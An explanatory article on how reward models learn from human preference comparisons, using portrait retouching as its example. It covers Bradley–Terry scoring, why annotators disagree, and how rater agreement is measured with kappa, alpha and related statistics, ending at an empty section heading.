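# Human disagreement in preference labels and its effect on reward models

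## How does a reward model learn from people's choices?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as images or written answers, to predict which ones people prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to steer a second model that produces the images or text. The method is best known from chatbots as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but image generators and photo editors also use versions of it.

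Developers train reward models on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good photograph. Lambert gives this reason for collecting preferences in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and adds that people find it far easier to tell a good output from a bad one than to produce a good one. Comparing two answers is also easier than grading one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two answers is better.

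An annotator, a person who judges outputs to produce training labels, might be shown two retouched versions of the same portrait and asked which is better. The versions differ only in skin smoothing. Version A has light smoothing that leaves the pores visible, and version B has strong smoothing that makes the skin look almost like porcelain. No answer key exists for this question. *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of retouching for individual taste, starts from the observation that a single portrait has several professionally valid results, some more strongly smoothed than others, and that users disagree about which is best.

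### From candidates to scores

First, one or more editing models produce several candidate versions of the same source image. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model for edits requested in words. It used six editing models to produce twelve candidates for each instruction, and showed annotators seven of them, drawn at random. Human retouchers can supply the candidates instead. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 portraits from a public collection that holds three expert retouches of each.

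A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input. Three retouches of a portrait therefore yield three pairs, and an annotator labels all of them by ranking the three retouches. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 25 volunteers ranked every portrait's retouches, producing 25,000 rankings and 75,000 labelled comparisons. Because both retouches in a pair come from the same portrait, the face, pose and light stay fixed and the choice concerns the retouching. Pairing outputs for the same input is more a custom than a mathematical necessity. Sun, Shen and Ton's *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed the theory for text and found no inherent advantage in it.

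Developers collect labels in different ways. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset from a web application whose users compare two images for a prompt and may declare a tie. On other interfaces, annotators rate how much better the winner is on a scale of five or eight points, although Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Commercial image generators get labels as a by-product of use. For example, Midjourney shows a user four images and records the one the user picks. All these labels are relative, so an annotator who prefers A to B may still think both are bad retouches.

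The reward model is usually a large pretrained network with a small final part added to output a number. In the basic design of Wu and colleagues, the network takes in the source image, the instruction and one edited image, and returns one score. It scores A and B separately, and the two scores are compared only in the training objective.

Once trained, the reward model can score images that no annotator has looked at. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several candidates or to clean up a dataset. Wu and colleagues kept the 20,000 highest-scoring examples from a noisy collection and trained an image editor on those alone. That editor scored 7.1 out of 10 on an editing benchmark, against 6.7 for the same editor trained on the whole collection. The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts an image model to produce higher-scoring outputs. *BeautyGRPO*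 (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for face retouching.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, to turn people's choices into scores. The model also suits problems like ranking sports teams from match results. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought learning from human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and chatbot developers adopted the method a few years later.

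Write r(A) for the reward of version A and r(B) for the reward of version B. The rule is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Suppose the model gives the lightly smoothed version a reward of 2 and the strongly smoothed version a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. That chance would be 50% with a gap of 0, about 88% with a gap of 2, and about 95% with a gap of 3.

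*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic formula from a model of one person choosing between two options. The person perceives each option's reward plus some random error, and picks whichever seems larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. On this reading, the 73% in the example describes one person who picks A 73% of the time. When labels are pooled from many annotators, the same number also fits a crowd in which 73% always pick A and the rest always pick B. The formula uses one reward function for everybody and doesn't distinguish between these cases.

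It also leaves the rewards partly undetermined. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1, because only the gap enters the formula. Zeng and colleagues point out that many reward functions therefore fit the same choices equally well, unless one fixes the reward of some reference option. If every comparison is between retouches of the same portrait, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each portrait. We then can't tell from the labels whether a retouch that scores 2 on one person's portrait is better than one that scores 1 on someone else's.

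### What one label does

Training needs a measure of how badly the model's prediction fits the label. For a pair with a winner w and a loser l, this measure, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

The training loss is small when the model already gave the preferred response a much higher reward, and large when it ranked the two responses in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* accurately describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

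Differentiating the loss shows that one label raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by equal amounts, in proportion to 1 − σ(r(w) − r(l)), the probability the model had given to the other outcome. The table shows this update for the pair above, with starting rewards of 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, treating the rewards as numbers that can be adjusted independently.

| Annotator's choice | Loss before the step | Push on each reward | New r(A) | New r(B) | New gap |
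|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, light smoothing | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2.027 | 0.973 | 1.05 |
| B, strong smoothing | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.927 | 1.073 | 0.85 |

The unexpected label moves the rewards almost three times as far as the expected one. But even the expected label widens the gap, and would keep widening it if the same pair were repeated, because a lone label for A fits best when the gap is infinite. Other pairs, including any on which a second annotator made the opposite choice, keep the gap from growing indefinitely, as do limits on how long or how freely the network trains.

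Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a choice between two images shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. The reward model can only infer strength indirectly, from the way many different comparisons fit together, and they consider this hard to do reliably when each comparison appears only once.

In a real network the two rewards are not free numbers. They depend on millions or billions of shared parameters, and a label on one portrait shifts the scores of other portraits with similar skin. That is the point of the exercise, since the model has to score faces it has never met. But it has a side effect, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

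(σ(d) − 1) · ∇(r(w) − r(l)), with d = r(w) − r(l).

The first factor is the prediction error from the table. The second is how differently the network represents the two outputs. If it represents them almost identically, the upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser nearly cancel, so the update is weak even when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues confirmed this on text, finding that among pairs with the same prediction error, the gradient grew with the distance between the two representations. When they rescaled the updates to compensate, performance on the reasoning part of a standard reward-model test rose by more than 5%. They did not test portraits, but two retouches that differ only in how smooth the skin is seem likely to produce weak updates for the same reason.

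### The decision boundary

The decision boundary of a reward model is the set of response pairs with a reward gap of zero. The predicted winner changes when the gap changes sign.

An ordinary classifier that sorts retouched portraits into "acceptable" and "over-smoothed" takes one image at a time. Its boundary divides the space of images, so each image falls on one side or the other. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the boundary divides the space of image pairs instead, so the same retouch can win against one rival and lose to another.

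A pair is on the boundary when the model gives both images the same reward, meaning it predicts they are equally appealing, so the two images don't have to look alike. For example, a model might give a reward of 1 to a smoothing level of 20 on a scale of 100, 2 to a level of 40, and 1 again to a level of 60. The images at levels 20 and 60 would then form a boundary pair, although anyone could easily tell them apart.

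Sun and colleagues show that a reward model can be trained without comparing the two items in each pair. Their alternative to Bradley–Terry labels every winner as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, then fits an off-the-shelf classifier to the individual items. The classifier's output serves as the reward, and comparing two of these scores still gives the prediction for a pair. They argue that this is enough because picking the best output requires only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. Such a transformation leaves the decision boundary unchanged but can change the size of every gap between rewards. Whether the gaps matter depends on how the reward is used. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually better. That system needs to know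 how much people prefer one outcome to another.

### One vote or several

In the sports setting, every team plays many matches. Chatbots on public leaderboards that rank them by users' votes are also compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite one leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. In the data for a reward model, however, a given output typically appears in only one comparison, with one label. For example, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds Midjourney choices, each made by a single user, to its large set of image comparisons. Collecting one label per pair is cheap and covers many images, but it cannot show which pairs are disputed, meaning that annotators choose different winners. If the only annotator who saw the portrait likes porcelain skin, B is recorded as the winner even if other annotators would have chosen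 A.

Some projects pay for more votes. Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 annotators judge each pair in the rest of their dataset. An output's vote share is the fraction of annotators who prefer it, and a developer could train on that number directly. More often, developers give each pair a single majority label, the one with the most votes, and discard the minority votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice for reward models, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also notes that developers often reduce disagreement to a single label or treat it as noise.

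If ten annotators vote six to four for the lightly smoothed portrait, the majority label is the same as if they had voted ten to nothing, so the loss and its effect on the two rewards are also the same. The difference often can't be recovered later, because few preference datasets keep each annotator's label, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in two existing text datasets only because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual votes, which the original publications had left out.

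## Why do people disagree about retouched portraits?

When ten annotators split six to four over the lightly smoothed portrait, the four dissenting votes can have quite different causes. Separating four such causes is useful because a developer can fix only some of them.

A slip is a choice the annotator would take back. She might mean to pick the lightly smoothed portrait but click on the wrong image, or pick the heavily smoothed one without noticing that the smoothing erased part of an eyebrow.

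Annotators can be inconsistent without making a mistake. If two versions of a portrait seem about equally good to an annotator, they might pick A on Monday and B on Friday. This inconsistency is the random error in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula.

When a task is unclear, annotators interpret it differently. If the instructions only ask which portrait is better, one annotator may imagine a passport photo, where skin should look as it does in real life. Another may imagine a party photo, where some flattery is welcome. They might agree completely if they knew what the portrait was for.

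People also disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose two annotators know that the picture is for a party, look at it carefully, and would make the same choices again next week, but one likes visible pores and the other likes very smooth skin. Their ideal points, the amounts of smoothing they like best, are far apart.

A single recorded vote looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a developer has to let annotators correct wrong clicks, show them some pairs again, and tell them what the picture is for. Any disagreement that remains is probably due to differences in taste.

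In *PortraitAes*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort portraits into nine photographic intents and note that the same blur or lighting may weaken an identity portrait but support an artistic one. Their expert-written scoring rules prioritise recognisability and finish in functional and commercial portraits, and allow more stylisation in artistic ones. An AI model applied the rules to 1,600 portraits, and experts checked the borderline cases. The scores therefore reflect how professional standards vary with purpose, but don't measure how often ordinary annotators have different purposes in mind.

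The wording of the question can matter too. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate photographs of 100 men on a seven-point scale. They told some of the women to follow their own taste and the others to rate each face as people in general would. The average rating was 2.97 in the first group and 3.79 in the second. An annotator asked which portrait is "better" must decide for herself whether the question is about her own taste or other people's. The effect would probably be smaller in a comparison than these ratings suggest, because the second group rated nearly every face higher by a similar amount. Across faces, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98.

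### Raters who contradict themselves

People who rate the same faces twice don't reproduce their own ratings exactly. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, ran three experiments in which judges rated a set of faces twice, a week apart. The correlation between a judge's two sets of ratings averaged between 0.72 and 0.74. Leder and colleagues found an average of 0.80 for faces.

*SCUT-FBP* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2015) collected ratings of 500 portraits of Asian women from 75 people, on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters could change the rating they had just given, which let them fix some slips. The team also invited 20 of the raters back after one week and again after two. The correlation between a rater's sets of ratings averaged 0.727, and the averages for individual raters ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. The team used the repeat ratings to check the dataset's quality but did not correct anyone's scores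 with them.

A larger successor, *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), did use repeated ratings for correction. It had 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 rate 5,500 faces, with about 10% of the faces randomly shown a second time. If the correlation between a volunteer's two scores for the same faces was below 0.7, the volunteer rated again to decide the final score. The threshold presumably applied to a volunteer's repeated faces taken together, since a single face doesn't yield a correlation. It is fairly demanding, since several of the 20 people who re-rated the smaller dataset averaged less than 0.7, although they had waited at least a week between sessions.

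Re-rating addresses inconsistency and perhaps slips, but not differences in taste. A volunteer who reliably likes faces that everybody else dislikes will pass the check. Liang and colleagues also looked for outliers, defined as scores more than two points from the average of all 60 volunteers. Only 0.3% to 0.4% of scores qualified, which they took as a sign of reliable labelling. But two points is a wide margin on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score outside it could be a wrong click or a strong minority opinion.

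### How much taste in faces people share

Psychologists have studied taste in unretouched faces for decades, and most who wrote about it stressed how much people agree. Hönekopp argued that their evidence couldn't support this conclusion. Researchers usually averaged the ratings of many judges and reported, correctly, that the averages were reliable. But with enough judges, averages become reliable even if any two judges hardly agree. He calculated that 80 judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10 would still produce averages with a reliability of 0.90. When the raters in the 2015 dataset were repeatedly divided into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.97, whereas the ratings of two individual judges in Hönekopp's experiments correlated at between 0.31 and 0.43 on average.

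A low correlation between two judges doesn't prove that their tastes differ, since both may be inconsistent. If judges' ratings correlated at only 0.40 with their own ratings a week later, then 0.40 between different judges would be about the highest correlation we could expect. To tell whether tastes differ, we need to compare judges' agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this comparison for several kinds of judgement. When people rated unfamiliar faces on gender, they correlated at 0.87 with themselves and at 0.79 with one another, so nearly everything stable in their ratings was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for personal standards.

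Hönekopp's method turns this comparison into a single number. Every judge rates every face twice, and the analysis splits the variance of the ratings into components:

- The face component is how much the faces differ in average rating. It represents shared taste.
- The judge-by-face component is how far individual judges depart from the average on particular faces, and do so both times. It represents private taste.
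- The error component is what changes from one session to the next.

The private share is then

private share = V(judge × face) / (V(judge × face) + V(face)).

In Hönekopp's first experiment, the components were 0.694 for private taste and 0.721 for shared taste, so the private share was 0.694 / 1.415 = 0.49. The table gives the results for his three experiments and for the two groups studied by Leder and colleagues, who copied his method.

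| Study | Judges | Faces | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, experiment 1 | 31 white adults | 77 white women and men | 0.49 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 2 | 31 Asian, Black and white adults | 60 Asian, Black and white women and men | 0.56 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 3 | 100 students | 54 white women and men | 0.44 |
| Leder and colleagues, own taste | part of a group of 95 women | 100 white men | 0.36 |
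| Leder and colleagues, other people's taste | the rest of the group | the same 100 men | 0.27 |

Both studies also report a version of the index that counts a judge's general generosity or severity as taste. This version gives higher figures, from 0.57 to 0.65 in Hönekopp's experiments. The lower figures are the relevant ones for preference pairs, because an annotator who finds every face attractive still has to pick one of two.

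Private taste accounts for between about a third and a little over half of the stable variation in how people rate faces. It accounts for more in some other domains. In the study by Leder and colleagues, the women who followed their own taste also rated 100 abstract artworks, and the private share for those ratings was 0.74. People judge a retouched portrait partly on the face and partly on the style, so neither estimate applies directly to retouching.

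Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer came to a similar conclusion from a much larger sample. They tested the face preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers online, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). They estimated that one person's view of who is attractive is about 50% in agreement with other people's and 50% in disagreement, Medical News Today reported. They then compared twins to find out where the disagreement comes from. If genes set a person's taste, identical twins should agree with each other much more than non-identical twins do. They found that the differences come mainly from experience, most of it not shared even by twins. A later twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, also found only small genetic effects on which images people prefer, including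 scenes and abstract images, but a substantial genetic influence on how typical a person's taste is.

If taste comes from experience, a developer's choice of annotators matters. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 may have grown up seeing similar faces and filters, so they could agree with one another more than with an older customer.

Agreement seems to be strongest at the extremes. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, cite earlier reviews that say it is unlikely that some people find a face very attractive while others find it very unattractive. In the 2015 dataset of Xie and colleagues, ratings varied most for portraits with an average between 2.5 and 3.5, and least for those with an average close to 1 or 5. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, since a face can only average close to 5 if almost everybody gives it a 5. But people can disagree even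 about the top-rated face. In Hönekopp's second experiment, at least one judge ranked the face with the highest average rating first out of 60, and another ranked it 30th.

### Two edits of the same face

All of these studies compare the faces of different people, while a preference pair for a retouching model holds two edits of one face. The difference is easy to see if we write an annotator's liking for an edit as a sum of four parts:

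liking = S(face) + P(annotator, face) + s(edit) + p(annotator, edit).

S is how attractive people in general find the face, and P is this annotator's private liking for it. The small letters stand for what the edit adds to this particular face, s in everybody's eyes and p in this annotator's eyes only. When the annotator compares edits A and B, both S and P appear on each side and cancel. What remains is

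(s(A) − s(B)) + (p(annotator, A) − p(annotator, B)).

The face studies measured the two parts that cancel when annotators compare edits of the same face, so they don't establish how much people agree about edits. Annotators could agree on who is beautiful but split evenly over skin smoothing, or disagree about a face but all reject an edit that bends the jaw.

The face studies can show how much agreement depends on the choice of images. Hönekopp reanalysed his data after dividing the faces by average rating. The private share rose to 0.84 among the faces in the middle half, which people on average found about equally attractive, and fell to 0.35 among those in the top and bottom quarters. This was mainly because the shared component was much smaller for the middle faces, at 0.13 compared with 1.26 for the extreme ones. The private component was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.64 and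 0.68.

If the components are independent and normally distributed, two judges choosing between a pair of faces prefer the same one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the shared component divided by the sum of the shared, private and error components. Averaged over the three experiments, these components for all faces are 0.68, 0.66 and 0.43, so ρ is 0.38 and two judges agree on about 63% of pairs. For the middle faces, if the error stays the same, ρ is 0.11 and they agree on about 53%, compared with 50% by chance. To calculate the chance that one judge makes the same choice a week later, we count the private component as shared, since it is common to both ratings. That chance falls much less, from about 77% for all faces to 72% for the middle faces.

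Choosing between two competent retouches of one portrait is probably more like choosing between two faces of average attractiveness than between a fashion model and a plain passer-by. Both retouches are decent, and neither is obviously better. If this analogy holds, we should expect people to disagree about many such pairs, and stable personal preferences to explain a good part of the disagreement.

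Makeup is a closer comparison, because researchers can photograph the same person with and without it. Jones and Kramer (2016), in *Facial Cosmetics and Attractiveness*, collected ratings of 33 YouTube models before and after professional makeup. The makeup changed attractiveness by less than the models differed from one another, which fits the idea that two versions of one face differ less than two people's faces do. In *Makeup increases attractiveness in male faces*, subtle makeup raised the average rating slightly, but 4 of the 20 men didn't look more attractive with it.

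The best amount of makeup is also unsettled. In *Who's Behind the Makeup?*, Aguinaldo and Peissig (2021) showed raters 35 faces with no makeup, light makeup and heavy makeup. Raters found the heavy makeup more attractive than the light, which contradicted earlier research. This may be because the women in this study applied their own makeup, whereas professionals applied it in the earlier work. These findings are all about average ratings, so they don't show how much individual raters disagreed about the right amount.

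### Causes of disagreement in text

We have to turn to chatbot answers for a count of the causes of disagreement in real preference data. Zhang and colleagues studied disputed pairs in two text datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators from a pool of 189 compared each pair and said whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including disputed ones that its creators left out of the original release. Three to five annotators, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the United States, scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

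Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting disputes in which every vote was a tie or a slight preference.

They read 100 randomly chosen disputed pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
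| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
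| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so a typical disputed pair had more than one cause. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better. Most pairs in the aesthetic category come from creative writing, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Aesthetic taste played a part in about 5% of all pairs in each dataset, calculated by multiplying its share of the disputed pairs by the share of pairs in dispute.

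Three authors then labelled 50 new disputed pairs from each dataset to test whether they would find the same causes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa counted a match only if two authors chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is respectable for such a task, but even the people who invented the categories often differed in applying them. The samples were also small, so the gap between 14% and 22% for aesthetic taste could be chance.

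Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table gives this some support, since style comes up far more often than errors. But its error category combines what we have called slips with differences closer to taste. It includes pairs in which some annotators missed a mistake, which is a slip, and pairs in which they noticed the mistake but gave it different weight. The taxonomy also has no category for inconsistency. To someone reading the pair afterwards, an annotator who wavered between two answers of different lengths would look like one with a firm view on length.

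People probably disagree about retouched portraits for identifiable reasons too, including vague requests. The percentages don't carry over to portraits, because they depend heavily on the requests in a dataset. For example, the two causes in the refusal rows are common in MultiPref and absent from HelpSteer2. Retouching has no real counterpart to refusals or technical complexity. The amount of smoothing is perhaps most like the length of an answer, since some people want more and others want less, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Mistakes are also harder to establish in portraits than in text. A wrong sum is wrong for everyone, but removing a mole may ruin the likeness or be exactly what the sitter hoped for.

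## How is disagreement measured?

Suppose ten annotators compare the lightly and the strongly smoothed portrait, and six choose the light one. The light version has a vote share of 0.6. To describe how divided the annotators are, whichever version wins, researchers often use entropy. For a vote share p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 bits when everybody agrees and 1 bit when the votes split evenly. A nine-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a six-to-four vote 0.97, so disagreement on this portrait pair is close to the maximum. Ten votes are a small sample, though. If people in general were evenly split on the pair, ten votes would still come out six to four or more lopsided about three times in four.

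The agreement rate is the chance that two annotators give the same pair the same label. If k of n annotators choose A, then

agreement = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

If six of ten annotators chose the light version, two of the ten picked at random agree with probability 42/90 = 0.47, so they are more likely to disagree than agree. In a large population with the same vote share, the probability would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The agreement rate of a whole dataset, written a below, is the average of this probability over its comparison pairs.

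In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 people with design experience judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. On average, two of these people picked the same winner 62.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who had 25 volunteers rank portrait retouches, don't report an agreement rate.

### Agreement beyond chance

Annotators who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so 62.4% is less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The usual formula is

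κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the app-screen data, A and B won about equally often, so P_e is 0.5 and

κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248.

The annotators also said whether the winner was "better" or "much better", which makes four possible labels. Two annotators chose exactly the same label 38.6% of the time. To find the chance rate, we need to know how common each label was: 37.0% for "A better", 38.6% for "B better", 11.8% for "A much better" and 12.6% for "B much better". Two people who picked labels at random with these frequencies would match with probability

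P_e = 0.370² + 0.386² + 0.118² + 0.126² = 0.316,

which gives κ = (0.386 − 0.316) / (1 − 0.316) = 0.10.

Several measures follow this pattern but differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in the data they can handle. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes these differences.

| Measure | Number of annotators | Basis of the chance estimate | Suitable data |
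|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Two or more | None | Any labels, as a first look |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each annotator's own label frequencies | Two people who label the same pairs |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Everybody's labels pooled | The same number of votes on every pair |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Everybody's labels pooled | Varying numbers of votes, missing labels, graded labels |

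*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance rate for Cohen's kappa as P_e = Σ p₁(c) · p₂(c), where p₁(c) and p₂(c) are how often the first and second annotators choose label c. If one annotator chooses light smoothing on 80% of portraits and the other on 50%, P_e is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. When a dataset has more than two annotators, researchers can calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and average the results.

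Fleiss' kappa measures agreement across the whole group of annotators. Its observed agreement on a pair with n votes is Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / [n(n − 1)], where n(c) is the number of votes for label c. With two labels, this is the formula used above for the ten annotators. Its chance rate, P_e, comes from the label frequencies pooled across annotators. For the two annotators in the last example, the pooled frequency of light smoothing is 65%, so P_e would be 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545.

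Krippendorff's alpha is written in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o measures how much the annotators' labels differ and D_e how much they would differ by chance. For the app screens, this is 1 − 0.376/0.5 = 0.248. Alpha suits datasets like that of Ma and colleagues, where some pairs have more votes than others. James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, but this is only approximately true, and only if the two use each label about equally often.

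With two labels, all three measures are 0.248 for the app screens. With four labels, the average Cohen's kappa is 0.114 and alpha is 0.104. The difference between kappa and alpha is probably due to the annotators' individual habits, which only Cohen's kappa takes into account. One person used the "much better" labels in 0.2% of judgments and another in 94%, and two such people would rarely match by chance.

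*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* repeats a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. By that standard, the app-screen labels are poor. But James cites work arguing that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks. Low values are common when people judge by preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also found an alpha of 0.25 for choices between chatbot answers.

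In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to rank AI-generated graphic designs, and compared their level of agreement with that of people ranking sushi, films and AI-generated images. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, or 2a − 1 if a is the share in the same order. Tau averaged 0.14 for sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for images from four leading generators. For the designs it ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the criterion, so the designers agreed with each other about as much as people ranking sushi did.

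### Graded labels

The four-label figure of 0.10 is harsh, because it counts "A better" against "A much better" as a complete disagreement, just like "A much better" against "B much better". Weighted kappa, for two annotators, gives partial credit:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

If we number the labels from 1 for "A much better" to 4 for "B much better", linear weights make the penalty equal to the distance between two labels. Quadratic weights square that distance, so the penalty is 1 for neighbouring labels and 9 for opposite ends of the scale. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha gives similar partial credit for any number of annotators. It raises the four-label figure for the app screens from 0.104 to 0.265, according to *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026). For the graded text preferences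 Zhang and colleagues studied, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

Weighting can treat two disagreements as equal even when they affect a reward model differently. On this four-label scale, "A better" against "B better" counts as 1, and so does "A better" against "A much better". If a developer trains only on which response won, the first disagreement reverses the label and the second leaves it unchanged, so the plain two-label figure is more relevant.

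### Lopsided labels

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree almost all the time. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance is also 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995, so kappa is exactly 0. This makes some sense, since the annotators disagreed on the only pair that either of them rejected.

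*High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that this paradox tends to appear once one label makes up more than 60% of the total. It recommends Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance rate. With two labels, that rate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled frequency of one label, so it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. For the 200 test items, AC1 is 0.995. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so a developer who switches between them can't treat a higher value as an improvement in agreement.

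For preference pairs, the skew may depend on how the developer names the labels. Suppose that for every portrait, 90% of annotators prefer light smoothing to strong. Two annotators then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the labels are "light" and "strong", the chance rate is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the labels are "left" and "right", and the light version appears on a random side, the chance rate is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

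Both values are correct. The first shows that annotators disagree about which portraits are exceptions to the general preference for light smoothing, while the second shows that they mostly agree on the winner. Since a reward model learns from winners, the second is usually the better guide to its training data. But the first is a concern for a developer who wants the model to learn when strong smoothing suits a portrait.

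### What a single figure hides

Very different datasets can have the same alpha. The table compares two imaginary ones, each with an agreement rate of 0.624 and balanced labels.

| | Mild doubt everywhere | Consensus or deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | About 75% to 25% on every pair | Unanimous on 24.8% of pairs, even on the rest |
| Agreement rate | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.248 | 0.248 |
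| Average entropy | 0.81 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Average share of the larger side | 74.9% | 62.4% |

Every pair in the first dataset has a response that most annotators prefer, and enough votes would reveal it. But three quarters of the pairs in the second dataset have no such response, however many votes are collected. A developer can distinguish the datasets by checking the vote shares of individual pairs.

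Real datasets are usually somewhere in between. The 20 annotators split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of the 600 app-screen pairs. Agreement averaged 72% for forms, but only 54% to 57% for login flows, camera interfaces and media players. Peng and colleagues think people agree more about screens with a structured layout and an obvious main action. Agreement in a portrait dataset might vary in a similar way, with high agreement about stray hairs and low agreement about smoothing. Its overall alpha would then depend on how many pairs of each kind the developer included.

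The average can also hide an unusual annotator. Zhu and colleagues had two groups of five designers. In one group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the other, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on three of four criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such annotators' labels less weight or collecting a second round of labels, rather than excluding them. Agreement figures alone can't show whether an unusual annotator is careless or has unusual taste.

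### Asking the same person twice

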